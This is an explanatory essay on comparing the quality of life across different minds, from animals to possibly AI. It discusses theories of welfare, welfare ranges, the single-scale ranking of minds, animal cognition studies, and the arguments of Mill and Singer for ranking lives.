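# Do richer cognitive capacities make a life better? Comparing the quality of lives across minds

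## What it means for one mind's life to be better than another's

Moral philosophers and animal welfare scientists sometimes compare how well lives go for creatures with very different minds, such as a person and a dog, a cow and a hen, or perhaps one day a person and a machine. Many philosophers assume that a creature with richer mental abilities can have a better life than one with poorer abilities. This intuitive assumption rests on several ideas that are easy to confuse.

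A family dog eats well, sleeps on the sofa and greets every visitor with delight. His owner is moderately contented. She likes her work most of the time, but she worries about money and does not see her friends enough. Which has the better life? The philosopher Višak asks a similar question about herself and her playful, carefree dog in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022).

Saying that one life is better than another can mean at least four things. It can mean that the life is in fact going better, in which case a happy dog may well be better off than its worried owner. It can mean that the life could go better, given the kind of being whose life it is; perhaps the owner could have a better life than the dog ever could, even if she never does. It can mean that the being counts for more morally, so that a rescuer should carry the owner out of a burning house before the dog. Or it can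 mean that the being is more accomplished, as the owner is because she has a language and a profession and can do long division. People move between these meanings without noticing. Someone who thinks the owner's life is obviously better because she can read Tolstoy has shown that she is more accomplished, but needs further argument to show that her life is better in any of the other senses.

Laws already depend on comparisons of this kind. Višak notes that Dutch law allows a farmer to take a calf from its mother immediately after birth, but not a piglet. The Netherlands also decided to ban mink farms on welfare grounds, which raises the question of whether mink fare worse than caged hens. She suspects that the different treatment of calves and piglets is about money, since farmers milk cows but not sows. But the rule is part of animal welfare legislation, so it is fair to ask whether the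 welfare of calves and piglets justifies it.

### Welfare and three theories of it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. To distinguish this from other kinds of goodness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Welfare can also be negative. A life of terrible, unending agony is worse for the person living it than no life at all. A theory of welfare tries to identify what is ultimately good for an individual, so it sets aside whatever is good only as a means. Food and shelter, for example, are good for a dog, but perhaps only because they make him happier.

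Such theories usually fall into three families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some philosophers want more categories, as in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, but most writers on animals and AI use these three. The example of a woman who spends ten years writing a very good novel can illustrate all of them.

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. On this theory, the novel improves the woman's life only to the extent that her pleasure in writing it and having written it exceeds the misery it causes her. Suppose she had instead spent those ten years attached to an experience machine, a device the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, which gave her a perfect illusion of writing the same book. If the experiences feel alike, a hedonist of the usual kind must conclude that her life goes equally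 well either way. Many people find this very hard to believe. Hedonists can answer that believing in the value of really writing itself promotes pleasure, since people who care about an activity for its own sake tend to enjoy it more than people who chase enjoyment. The encyclopedia's entry treats the dispute as unsettled and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine.

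According to desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants. The woman wanted to write a great novel, not just to feel as though she were writing one, so on the machine her desire goes unfulfilled and her life is worse for it. A stranger consequence, as Hooker explains in *The Elements of Well-Being*, is that a fulfilled desire counts whether or not the person knows about it. If she writes a great novel but dies convinced that it is a failure, her life went better in that respect than she realised. Critics object that the theory has things backwards, since she wants to write the novel because she thinks it worth writing, and her wanting to write it does not make it worth writing.

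On objective list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a being whatever its attitude to them. The philosopher Christopher Heathwood's sample list is happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, rational activity, creative activity and being respected. Writing a great novel is creative activity of a high order, so it makes the woman's life better even if she took little pleasure in the work and had stopped caring about it by the end. On the machine she gets only the happiness. Critics often call the theory élitist because it implies that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders respond by adopting a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list count only when the person does enjoy or want them. Others accept that the theory is élitist but reply that this doesn't make it false.

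Whether a dog's life is worse because he will never write a novel depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, it matters only whether he gets as much pleasure in other ways. A desire theorist can point out that he never wanted to write one. An objective list theorist may have to conclude that his life lacks a good that a novelist's contains, and much of the dispute about animals and other minds starts from that possibility. These comparisons assume that the same theory applies to dogs and humans. Most philosophers think it does, though a few, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued for one account of welfare for humans and another for other animals.

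### How well a life could go

An individual's capacity for welfare is how good or bad a life its nature allows, whatever its actual circumstances. A sow in a crate too narrow to turn around in has a bad life, and the crate is so objectionable partly because her life could go far better. But "could" needs some limit. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, imagines a life-prolonging experience machine in which mice live for hundreds of years in extreme pleasure. Such a machine may be physically possible, but Lohmar doesn't count it toward a mouse's capacity for welfare because nothing like it is a realistic prospect for a mouse.

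The welfare range is the distance between the worst and the best welfare level an individual can have at a time. In *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, a guide to how the research group Rethink Priorities compares species, Bob Fischer multiplies this range by lifespan to get capacity for welfare. (Lohmar uses "welfare range" for the lifetime quantity.) Lifespan alone can make a large difference. Višak thinks that a cat and a human have the same capacity at any given moment, but that longer lives have room for more welfare. Faria (2024), in a review of *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, points out that Višak therefore has to accept that a cat whose days are as good as a human's is still worse off over its life as a whole.

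A greater capacity for welfare does not guarantee a better life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chicken's welfare can range from −2 to +2 and a cow's from −5 to +5, where zero is neither good nor bad for the animal. A cow at +4 is better off than any chicken can be, and one at −4 is worse off than any chicken. Yet a healthy but bored cow at +1 is worse off than a chicken at +2, even though only the chicken is at the top of its range. So someone who knows only the two ranges cannot tell which animal is better off.

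It is also easy to confuse an animal's welfare on the common scale with how well it is doing for its kind. Suppose a caged chicken is at −1, halfway to the worst a chicken can suffer, and a sick cow is at −1.5, 30% of the way to the worst for a cow. The chicken is doing worse for its kind, but the cow has lower welfare. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, whom Višak quotes, regard judgements within a species as relatively easy. It is harder to find out how wide one creature's welfare range is compared with another's.

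The width of a creature's welfare range can greatly affect how much an improvement in its life is worth. Fischer supposes, for illustration, that humans have a range of 100 points and chickens a range of 10, from −5 to +5, and that moving from a conventional cage to an aviary raises the average hen from −2.5 to −1.25. The gain is 1.25 points. If hens had a range as wide as the human one, the same move would be worth 12.5. Scoring every creature from −1 (its own worst) to +1 (its own best) would avoid the need to compare ranges, but Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, explain that such a model may mislead. If some creatures can have more intense experiences than others, one creature's +1 need not equal another's.

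Theories of welfare also imply different widths for welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that switching theories would probably change the estimated gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten. The argument assumes that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare even if hedonism is false, which a convinced objective list theorist may not accept.

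A wide welfare range does not guarantee a high maximum. An animal whose welfare ran from −9 to +1 would have the same ten-point range as the cow, but could never do as well as a chicken at +2. Fischer assumes for simplicity that ranges are symmetrical around zero, and he grants that the matter deserves more attention. Without that assumption, we cannot infer how good a species' best life is from evidence that it can suffer more than others.

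### Moral status and accomplishment

Moral status is how much a being's interests count morally, as distinct from how well its life goes. Suppose that a rescuer can save either a human or a rabbit from death, and that she ought to save the human. It is tempting to infer that the human has the higher status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* entry cautions against the inference. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, for different reasons, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. If they are right, the rescuer has a stronger reason to save the human simply because the human stands to lose more, and the two could still have exactly the same status. (McMahan thinks that their status does differ, but he has other grounds for it.)

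Fischer makes a similar point by comparing welfare to water and individuals to buckets. Some individuals may be able to hold more welfare than others, but that does not make them matter more. He assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Philosophers who believe in degrees of moral status reject this, and would give a unit of welfare more weight in a person than in a mouse. Their view concerns how moral agents should act, and does not change how well off the person or the mouse is.

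According to one common view, a sentient being has moral status because it has a capacity for welfare. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) defends the rival view that it has status because it has a level of welfare.

Accomplishment is also distinct from welfare. Aristotle argued that the characteristic activity of human beings is to exercise reason, and that the human good lies in exercising it well. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being objects that he appears to conflate what is good for a person with what is morally good. A just and brave person may be a fine example of humanity without doing what is best for herself. The same distinction applies across species. The woman can do algebra and her dog cannot, which makes her better at mathematics, but we still need to explain how algebra benefits her. Perfectionists answer that things are good for humans because they perfect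 human nature, but that is a substantive theory of welfare that a hedonist will not accept.

### The single-scale assumption

The idea that richer minds make better lives possible can now be broken into three claims.

1. Minds can be ranked by overall mental capacity.
2. Lives can be ranked by welfare, even when creatures of different kinds live them.
3. A higher place in the ranking of minds brings a higher attainable place in the ranking of lives.

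Together, these claims make up the single-scale assumption, or scalar-spectrum assumption. The third claim is about what a creature could attain, so a miserable genius is not a counterexample.

Writers usually rely on this assumption without stating it. R. G. Frey wrote in 1996, in a passage Višak quotes, that the fullest mouse life there has ever been "does not approach the full life of a human", and gave the difference in capacities as the reason. Lohmar starts from the idea that many species seem to have far smaller welfare ranges than humans. Among his reasons are that their brains are less developed and might allow only weaker pleasures and pains, and that they may be unable to attain goods such as scientific understanding. He hedges all of this, and reasonably spends little time on it, because his topic is whether benefits to a great many such animals could outweigh saving a human life.

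Some work ranks minds without ranking their lives. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe a spectrum of behavioural complexity from microbes and inanimate objects to adult humans. They place simple sensors near the microbes and language agents (AI systems that use a language model to plan and act) near the adult humans. They use the spectrum to think about which systems have welfare at all, and it does not commit them to any view about whose life is better. But a reader who has accepted a single ranking of minds may find it natural to rank lives the same way.

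The claims that minds can be ranked and that lives can be compared can fail separately. One creature may be ahead of another in one ability and behind in a second, which makes it hard to rank their minds overall. Višak assumes that lives can be compared across species in principle. She observes that laypeople and experts readily make such comparisons, that laws on animal experiments require them, and that we use the word "welfare" for every species. This is good evidence that people compare lives, but weaker evidence that there are facts that could make the comparisons correct. Whether such facts exist is a more basic question than how to measure welfare. When two dogs get the same treat and one heart beats faster, an observer may be unable to tell which dog enjoys it more, yet there may still be a fact about which one does.

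Someone can also accept both rankings but deny that they match. Višak does not dispute that people have abilities that dogs and mice lack, but she doubts that these abilities matter for welfare.

Philosophers have taken three main positions. The difference view is that beings with different cognitive or emotional capacities have different capacities for welfare. Višak considers this view perhaps the dominant one among philosophers who write on the subject, and Shelly Kagan defends it by appeal to an objective list. The equality view, which is Višak's own, is that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, despite their different mental capacities. The incomparability view is that there is no common standard by which the lives of different kinds of creature are better or worse than one another. Korsgaard's work points towards this view.

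These views differ greatly in practice. Višak compares a barely happy human with the happiest of pigs. If the difference view is correct, the human may be much better off than the pig, but if the equality view is correct, she is probably worse off, since she may have many unmet needs and the pig may have none. An incomparabilist would refuse to rank the two.

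## Whether mental capacities can be ranked on one scale

The first part of the single-scale assumption is that minds form one ranking. If this is wrong, some pairs of minds cannot be ranked against each other, so we cannot always tell who could have the better life by comparing their ranks.

### From the ladder of nature to Darwin

Historians usually trace the idea of a single scale to Aristotle and his ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*. According to Arthur Lovejoy's history of the subject, *The Great Chain of Being*, Aristotle did not try to fit all animals into one scheme. He saw that animals differ in many ways, including habitat, anatomy, senses and intelligence, and apparently also saw that a creature superior to another in one respect may be inferior in a different one. But he did propose some rankings, including one that sorted animals into eleven grades by how developed their offspring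 are at birth, with humans at the top and zoophytes (plant-like sea creatures) at the bottom. Later writers took the idea of a single ladder chiefly from him.

One of Aristotle's schemes ranked living things by the "powers of soul" they possess. Plants have only the power of nutrition, while humans have reason, and each higher order has all the powers of the orders below it plus one more. If minds were nested like this, we could rank them without deciding whether reason matters more than sensation, because every creature that reasons would also have sensation. But Aristotle's classes were few and very large, and Lovejoy points out that the kinds within a class could not necessarily be ranked in the same way. A trout and a bee, for example, would both have sensation but not reason, so the scheme doesn't rank one above the other.

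Medieval and early modern thinkers extended the ladder into a great chain of being, which ran by tiny steps from things that barely exist up to the most perfect being. The idea of tiny steps also came from Aristotle. Egan, in *Gaia and the Great Chain of Being*, quotes Aristotle's remark that there is "a continuous scale of ascent" from plants towards animals. Most educated people accepted the chain until the late eighteenth century.

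In *Notebook B*, a private notebook of 1837–38, Darwin drew the relations between species as a tree. Living species sit at the ends of separate twigs, some close together and others with an "immense gap of relation" between them. None is an earlier stage of another. He guessed that the parent of all armadillos might have been a brother of the Megatherium, an extinct giant sloth. He also called it absurd to speak of one animal as higher than another. He observed that people rank animals with the most developed intellect highest, but a bee would presumably rank them by instinct.

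He did not stick to this way of talking. When he published his views on the human mind in 1871, he wrote of animals "very low in the scale". He mainly argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though enormous, is one of degree and not of kind. He said other animals share our basic emotions and have memory, attention, imitation and some power of reasoning. He also thought that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape, which countless gradations fill, is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human.

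Minds that differ only in degree cannot necessarily be ranked on one scale. Suppose Ann has a larger vocabulary than Ben, and Ben has a better sense of direction than Ann. They differ only in degree, since each has some of both abilities, but we cannot conclude from this whose mind is greater overall. According to Darwin's continuity thesis, humans do not have a wholly new kind of mind. This could be true whether minds differ along one dimension or fifty.

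Some of Darwin's own examples suggest that ranking mental capacities takes more than one scale. A beaver can build a dam, and a spider a web, about as well on the first attempt as after long experience, but a person has to learn how to make even a stone hatchet. So people are far better than spiders at learning new skills but far worse at building complicated things without learning how.

Researchers continued to rank animals on a single ladder after Darwin. Romanes, in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), set out to report the "grade of psychological development" that each group of animals had reached. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman still wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". He had found that turtles learned like rats on spatial problems but like fish on visual ones, and concluded that, as one ascends the scale, new ways of learning appear in spatial tasks before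 visual ones. His results fit equally well with the view that there is no single scale, and that turtles are ahead of fish in one respect and level with them in another.

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the idea that animals' mental capacities can be ranked on one scale. Dewey (2007) gives a textbook version of the objection. Cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. Each lineage has evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect a smooth progression from rat to cat to monkey to human, in which a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat and a clever monkey like a dull human.

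This is a good objection to treating living animals as a record of progress towards humans, but it does not show that we cannot rank them. Cousins do not descend from each other, yet we can rank them by height. The family tree removes one reason for expecting a single order of minds, but whether one exists depends on what the animals can do. Gary Greenberg defends a modified ladder in *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos. He argues that evolution has produced successive levels of complexity, and that psychologists can usefully compare animals by level. Even if he is right, levels would order only broad groups, and two animals at the same level could still have quite different abilities.

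### Complete and partial orders

A distinction from mathematics clarifies the dispute. In a complete order, such as a ranking by height, we can compare any two items, and either one is higher or they are level. In a partial order, we can compare some pairs but not others. To illustrate, we can give three imaginary minds invented scores for each of three capacities.

| | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
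|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Mind B | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Mind C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

An uncontroversial rule ranks one mind above another if the first scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on at least one. Suppose minds A and B both rank above C by this rule, but A scores higher than B on one capacity and lower on another. The rule then does not rank A and B against each other, so it gives only a partial order.

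The rule cannot rank A and B, but this does not make them equal. If two things are exactly equal, a small improvement to one puts it ahead. But if A's third score rises from 5 to 5.1, A is still behind B on the second capacity, so the rule still cannot rank them.

To get a complete order, we need to decide how much each capacity counts. If the first gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.0, so A has the greater mind. If the second gets half the weight instead, and the other two get a quarter each, A scores 4.75 and B scores 5.75, so B has the greater mind. In this example A wins whenever the first capacity weighs more than the second, B wins whenever it weighs less, and they tie when the two weigh the same. C comes last whatever the weights, as long as every capacity counts for something.

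An overall score depends on the units used for each capacity as well as on the weights. Often we know only that one animal is better than another at something, not by how much. Suppose a different test of the second capacity puts the three minds in the same order, but B scores 12 instead of 7. With the original weights, B's overall score is now 6.25, against A's 6.0.

### What could justify the weights

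If mental abilities rise and fall together, almost any sensible way of weighting them will rank minds in the same order, so the choice of weights matters little. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often summarise this pattern with a single general factor. Something similar may hold among other primates. In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?*, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson (2006) pooled laboratory studies of non-human primates and found that some genera did better than others across many kinds of task. This is probably the best evidence that minds can be ranked on one scale, at least over a limited range.

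But the result depends on which tests are included. Researchers designed most of these tasks to study problem-solving that primates can do with their hands and eyes. Finding a fair set of tasks for a monkey, an octopus and a honeybee is much harder, and a set that included navigating home by the sun would favour different animals. A general factor also only summarises how test scores vary, so the abilities behind the scores may not be the ones that matter for other purposes, such as judging how good a life could be.

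Another answer is to weight each capacity by how useful it is for survival. Spatial memory would get a large weight for the Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird that hides pine seeds in thousands of places and has to find many of them again months later. It would get a smaller weight for an animal that grazes all year. The weights would change with the animal's way of life, and each species might well come out near the top of its own scale.

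The weighting best suited to questions about welfare ranks capacities by how much they add to the best life a creature could have. If friendship is a great good and remembering the positions of numerals is not, then the capacity for friendship should count for more. This could in principle produce a single ranking of minds, but we would have to know which capacities make better lives possible before we could construct it. The single-scale assumption was supposed to let us draw conclusions about lives from facts about minds. Under this weighting, the two rankings match because we used welfare to rank the minds, so the match is not independent evidence that richer minds have better lives.

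We may not need exact weights, though. If everyone agreed that the first capacity in the table matters more than the second, they could agree that A ranks above B, even if they disagreed about how much more it matters. Partial agreement about weights lets us rank more pairs than the simple rule does, without forcing an order on every pair.

### A developing child and an adult chimpanzee

Jeff McMahan's argument in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* seems to avoid weights altogether. He wants to show that it makes sense to compare a human being's psychological capacities with those of another animal. His interest is in moral status and disability, but the argument bears on any ranking of minds.

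McMahan begins with a human fetus that has just become conscious. He argues that its psychological capacities are uniformly lower than those of an adult chimpanzee, which has some self-consciousness, some understanding of words or signs, some capacity for social life and some ability to reason about means and ends. The fetus has none of these. Within a few years the child's capacities are uniformly higher than the chimpanzee's. Because the brain develops gradually, without a sudden leap, McMahan concludes that it is reasonable to suppose the child's capacities were "broadly comparable" to the chimpanzee's for some period in between.

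He concedes that psychological capacity is "multidimensional" and that perhaps no human being has exactly the same capacities as any animal. But he thinks the comparison at the lower end holds even if the conclusion about the middle is wrong. Anyone who denies that comparison has to name a capacity that the fetus has and the chimpanzee lacks, and explain why that capacity is relevant to moral status.

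The philosopher Eva Kittay, who defends the standing of people with severe cognitive disabilities, doubts that such comparisons are intelligible. In a 2005 passage that McMahan quotes, she responds to the question of whether there are humans with the cognition of a non-human animal by saying, "I do not know what that means." She also questions whether we could say "with any certainty" that a particular human has an animal's cognitive capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that the entry avoids McMahan's label for the people he has in mind because it builds in a comparison that some philosophers and disability scholars reject.

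Kittay's worry about certainty is partly about evidence. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* observes that we have some idea from our own experience of what self-awareness is like for humans, but for other animals we have to rely on behaviour, such as how they react to their reflections. Her worry about meaning would remain even if we could measure every capacity perfectly, because we would still need to know what "the same overall level" means.

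An example with two capacities shows what McMahan's argument can and can't establish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adult chimpanzee scores 6 for both spatial memory and communication, and that a child passes through five stages.

| | Spatial memory | Communication | Compared with the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2 | 1 | Lower on both |
| Stage 2 | 3 | 5 | Lower on both |
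| Stage 3 | 4 | 8 | Lower on one, higher on the other |
| Stage 4 | 5 | 9 | Lower on one, higher on the other |
| Stage 5 | 8 | 10 | Higher on both |

The child starts below the chimpanzee in every capacity and ends above it in every capacity. Suppose each ability grows smoothly, but the child overtakes the chimpanzee in communication well before overtaking it in spatial memory. Between those two points, neither mind ranks above the other, and the two never match on both capacities at once. So the child can rank clearly below the chimpanzee at first and clearly above it later, even if the two can't be ranked at every stage between.

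McMahan could reply that the child's *overall* level must still pass through the chimpanzee's at some point. Given any fixed set of weights, that's true, because a total that climbs smoothly from below 6 to above 6 must equal 6 somewhere. But when this happens depends on the weights. If the two capacities count equally, the child draws level at stage 3. If spatial memory counts three times as much as communication, the child draws level at stage 4. People can therefore agree that the child draws level at some point but disagree about when. If "broadly comparable" means only that neither mind is uniformly above the other, the conclusion follows easily, but it doesn't place the child and the chimpanzee at the same level on any scale.

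Kittay's doubt about what it means to call one mind less developed than another is therefore strongest for the middle of the range and weakest at the ends. If one mind is behind another in every respect, the meaning is clear without weighting capacities against each other.

Even at the ends, a lot depends on which capacities we include. Kittay reports that some people with severe cognitive disabilities unmistakably appreciate music. McMahan accepts that if no animal can do this, those people may fall outside his category, but he asks whether musical appreciation is relevant to moral status. Leaving out a capacity as irrelevant gives it a weight of zero. That may be reasonable, but relevance depends on the question. Enjoying music might make a person's life much better without affecting her moral status.

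### Where animals match or beat people

Animals have uneven abilities, although the most famous example is weaker than it first appeared. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) showed chimpanzees five numerals scattered across a touchscreen. After a fraction of a second, white squares covered the numerals, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals beneath them. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right, even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as Ayumu at 650 milliseconds, but fell to around 40% at 210.

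However, Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice at the task, both matched his accuracy. So the original comparison does not show that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and it may show only that practice makes a large difference.

Another difficulty is that a score on a task does not directly measure a capacity. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* describes a later, harder version of the task, with displays such as 5, 12, 13, 16 and 19. The chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals grew, even when the numerals stayed visible and there was nothing to remember. Part of their trouble was therefore with ordering two-digit numerals, and without that control condition the whole decline could have been mistaken for a limit of memory.

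Pigeons have outperformed students on versions of the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player may then stay or switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but most people find this hard to believe. In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010), Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder describe giving six pigeons a version with three lit keys and a reward of grain. The birds switched on about 36% of trials on the first day and about 96% on the thirtieth. After 200 trials of a similar game, students were still switching only about two-thirds of the time. The birds learned better from rewards, but this doesn't show that they were better at probability, since they had presumably learned which response was rewarded more often without understanding why. A person who follows the proof can switch every time from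 the start.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave a large battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees each succeeded about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. This resembles the middle of the invented table, where a child has overtaken the chimpanzee in one area but not yet in another.

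Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the social tests were unfair because a human experimenter tested both groups, so only the children were dealing with a member of their own species. If the critics are right, the gap in social ability between the children and the apes is smaller than the difference in scores, and the two profiles are more alike.

### Profiles instead of ranks

Some researchers have given up on a single ranking and describe each kind of animal by a profile. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, propose five dimensions along which conscious experience can vary:

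- how finely an animal perceives things
- how rich its positive and negative feelings are
- how unified its experience is at a time
- how far its experience connects past, present and future
- how aware it is of itself as distinct from the world

"Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) sketches possible profiles of consciousness for elephants, members of the crow family, and octopuses and their relatives. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, for example, so it is unclear how unified its experience is, regardless of its scores on the other dimensions. Even perception can't be measured with one number, since an animal may have a very fine sense of smell and poor eyesight. The profiles are tentative, and they describe consciousness, which may not vary with problem-solving or learning. But they show how scientists can describe large differences between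 minds without ranking them.

A defender of a single scale can fairly reply that humans still rank first. Adult humans are so far ahead in language, planning and abstract thought that they come first on almost any weighting that gives these abilities much importance, even if a chimpanzee or a pigeon does well on a few tasks. This reply helps much less with comparisons between other animals. There is no obvious reason to rank a crow above an octopus or the reverse, and a farmer or legislator deciding between hens and trout faces the same problem.

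Someone who believes that richer minds make better lives possible could therefore fall back on the weaker claim that a better life is possible for one mind than for another if the first is at least as capable in every relevant respect and more capable in some. This claim requires only a partial order, but it does not settle many of the comparisons people want to make, including the one between the hens and the trout.

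## Asking those who know both kinds of life

Even if minds can't be put in a single ranking, we might be able to compare two kinds of life directly by asking someone who has experienced both. If a woman has lived in Lagos and in Oslo, we can ask her which she preferred, and take her answer seriously without a theory of what makes a city good. Philosophers since Plato have applied the same idea to whole ways of living. As Crisp and Kringelbach recount in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (2017), Socrates distinguishes the pleasures of profit, honour and knowledge in the *Republic*, and thinks that only someone who has experienced all three can rank them. He concludes that this person is the philosopher, who puts knowledge first.

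### Mill's test for higher pleasures

The best-known version of the argument is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill was a hedonist, and critics called hedonism a doctrine fit only for swine. If pleasure is all that matters, a contented pig seems to have as good a life as anyone. Earlier hedonists could reply that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill agreed, but he also thought that some pleasures are better than others in quality, simply as pleasures. His argument has four steps.

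1. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then it is the more desirable pleasure.
2. If they would keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature allows, then it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters.
3. People who know both kinds of pleasure, and can enjoy both, markedly prefer a "manner of existence" that uses their higher faculties. Few humans would agree to become an animal in return for a full supply of animal pleasures, and no intelligent person would agree to become a fool.
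4. So it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. If the pig or the fool disagrees, it is because "they only know their own side of the question".

When experienced judges disagree about a question of value, Mill goes with the majority because he sees no alternative. Even to find out which of two pains is sharper, he argues, we can only ask people who have felt both.

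One difficulty is that many people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Mill attributes some of these choices to weakness, and compares them to ruining one's health while knowing that health matters more. He also considers people who loved everything noble when they were young and later sank into indolence. He believes they lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which he calls "a very tender plant", before they turned to lower pleasures, so they are no longer competent judges.

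Many people who settle for lower pleasures may have lost the capacity for higher ones. But unless we can check separately whether someone has lost it, the test can't produce a result against Mill, because settling for lower pleasures is enough to disqualify someone as a judge.

### From pleasures to lives

The first two steps of Mill's argument are about pleasures, and the third is about whole ways of living. In Gibbs's (1986) restatement, the argument establishes that the higher pleasures are superior in quality and intrinsically more desirable. Even if this is true, a conclusion about the lives of pigs and philosophers requires a further step.

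Suppose Maria would not give up good conversation for any number of hot baths. Conversation is then a higher pleasure for her by Mill's test. But a life with some good conversation and constant back pain need not be better than a painless life of baths, because how good a life is depends on more than the best kind of pleasure in it. The inference from higher pleasures to a better life is even weaker in Mill's own example, since his Socrates is dissatisfied and may not be getting many of the higher pleasures.

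Mill says that experienced judges can rank "modes of existence" as well as pleasures. But judging a mode of existence takes a different kind of experience. Someone who has enjoyed both roast beef and opera knows both pleasures, but she has only lived as a human being who enjoys both.

Mill tries to close the gap by distinguishing happiness from contentment. A creature with few capacities is easily contented because it can easily satisfy them all. Humans also have a sense of dignity, which Mill considers an essential part of happiness for anyone in whom it is strong. So Socrates can be less contented than the fool and still happier. This explains quite well why Socrates could not be happy living like a pig. But the pig presumably has no sense of dignity, so the explanation doesn't show that the pig is missing any happiness.

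Critics have also long asked whether this is still hedonism. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then quality is just quantity. If they are better for some other reason, something besides pleasure seems to matter. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, replies that quality and quantity are separate properties of pleasure, as they are of wine, and that both count. He thinks Mill can say this without dividing pleasures into two kinds. Crisp and Kringelbach argue that recent neuroscience counts against Mill's distinction. Brain research may well bear on whether eating and listening to music produce the same sort of pleasure, but it could not by itself show which of the two people with experience of both would refuse to give up.

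### Having been a horse

Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (third edition, 2011) compares lives directly rather than comparing their pleasures. Singer is replying to people who say that any ranking of lives is a prejudice in favour of our own species. A mouse can't study philosophy, they say, but its pleasures matter as much to it as philosophy does to the keenest philosopher. Singer thinks we can rank the two lives only if we find some neutral ground from which to compare them.

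He imagines that he can turn into a horse, with all and only a horse's mental experiences, and then back into a human, with all and only a human's. He can also enter a third state, in which he remembers exactly what both were like. In this state he is offered another life, as a horse or as a human. Either life would be about as good as such lives can reasonably be expected to be. He would in effect be deciding between the value of a horse's life to the horse and the value of a human's life to the human.

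Singer concludes that it makes sense to compare the lives of different species. He could intelligibly choose between them, whichever he preferred, so the claim that every being's life has equal value is on "very weak ground". He also concludes, more boldly, that in general, the more self-aware and rational a being is, and the wider its range of possible experiences, the more one would prefer its kind of life. He allows that some pairs, such as a fish and a snake, may be too hard to compare.

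Even the cautious conclusion needs more support than the story provides. Suppose two people enter the third state. One likes calm and chooses the horse's life, and the other likes variety and chooses the human's. Both choices make sense, but we learn only what each person likes. To show that one life is better, Singer would need people in the third state to agree, or some reason to trust one of them over the other. His bolder conclusion is a guess about what such people would say.

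The choice also depends on the conditions each creature lives in. Irvin (2004) argues in *Capacities, Context and the Moral Status of Animals* that higher capacities tend to bring more satisfaction only when their owner is free to pursue it. Someone who needs close relationships and is shut away from everyone may be much worse off than if she had never had the need. So a judge might prefer a good human life to a good horse's life, but a horse's life in a meadow to a human life in solitary confinement. Mill likewise accepts that extremely unhappy people would trade their lives for almost any other. This dependence on conditions limits what we can conclude about actual lives, but not about the best lives each creature could attain.

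Singer himself has doubts about this kind of argument. He thinks he can make some sense of the third state, but he grants that its coherence is open to question. He doubts that Socrates can really know the fool's enjoyment of simple things, untroubled by any wish to understand or improve the world. He also points out that Mill's reasoning ranks the lives of people with intellectual disabilities below other human lives, just as it does animals' lives.

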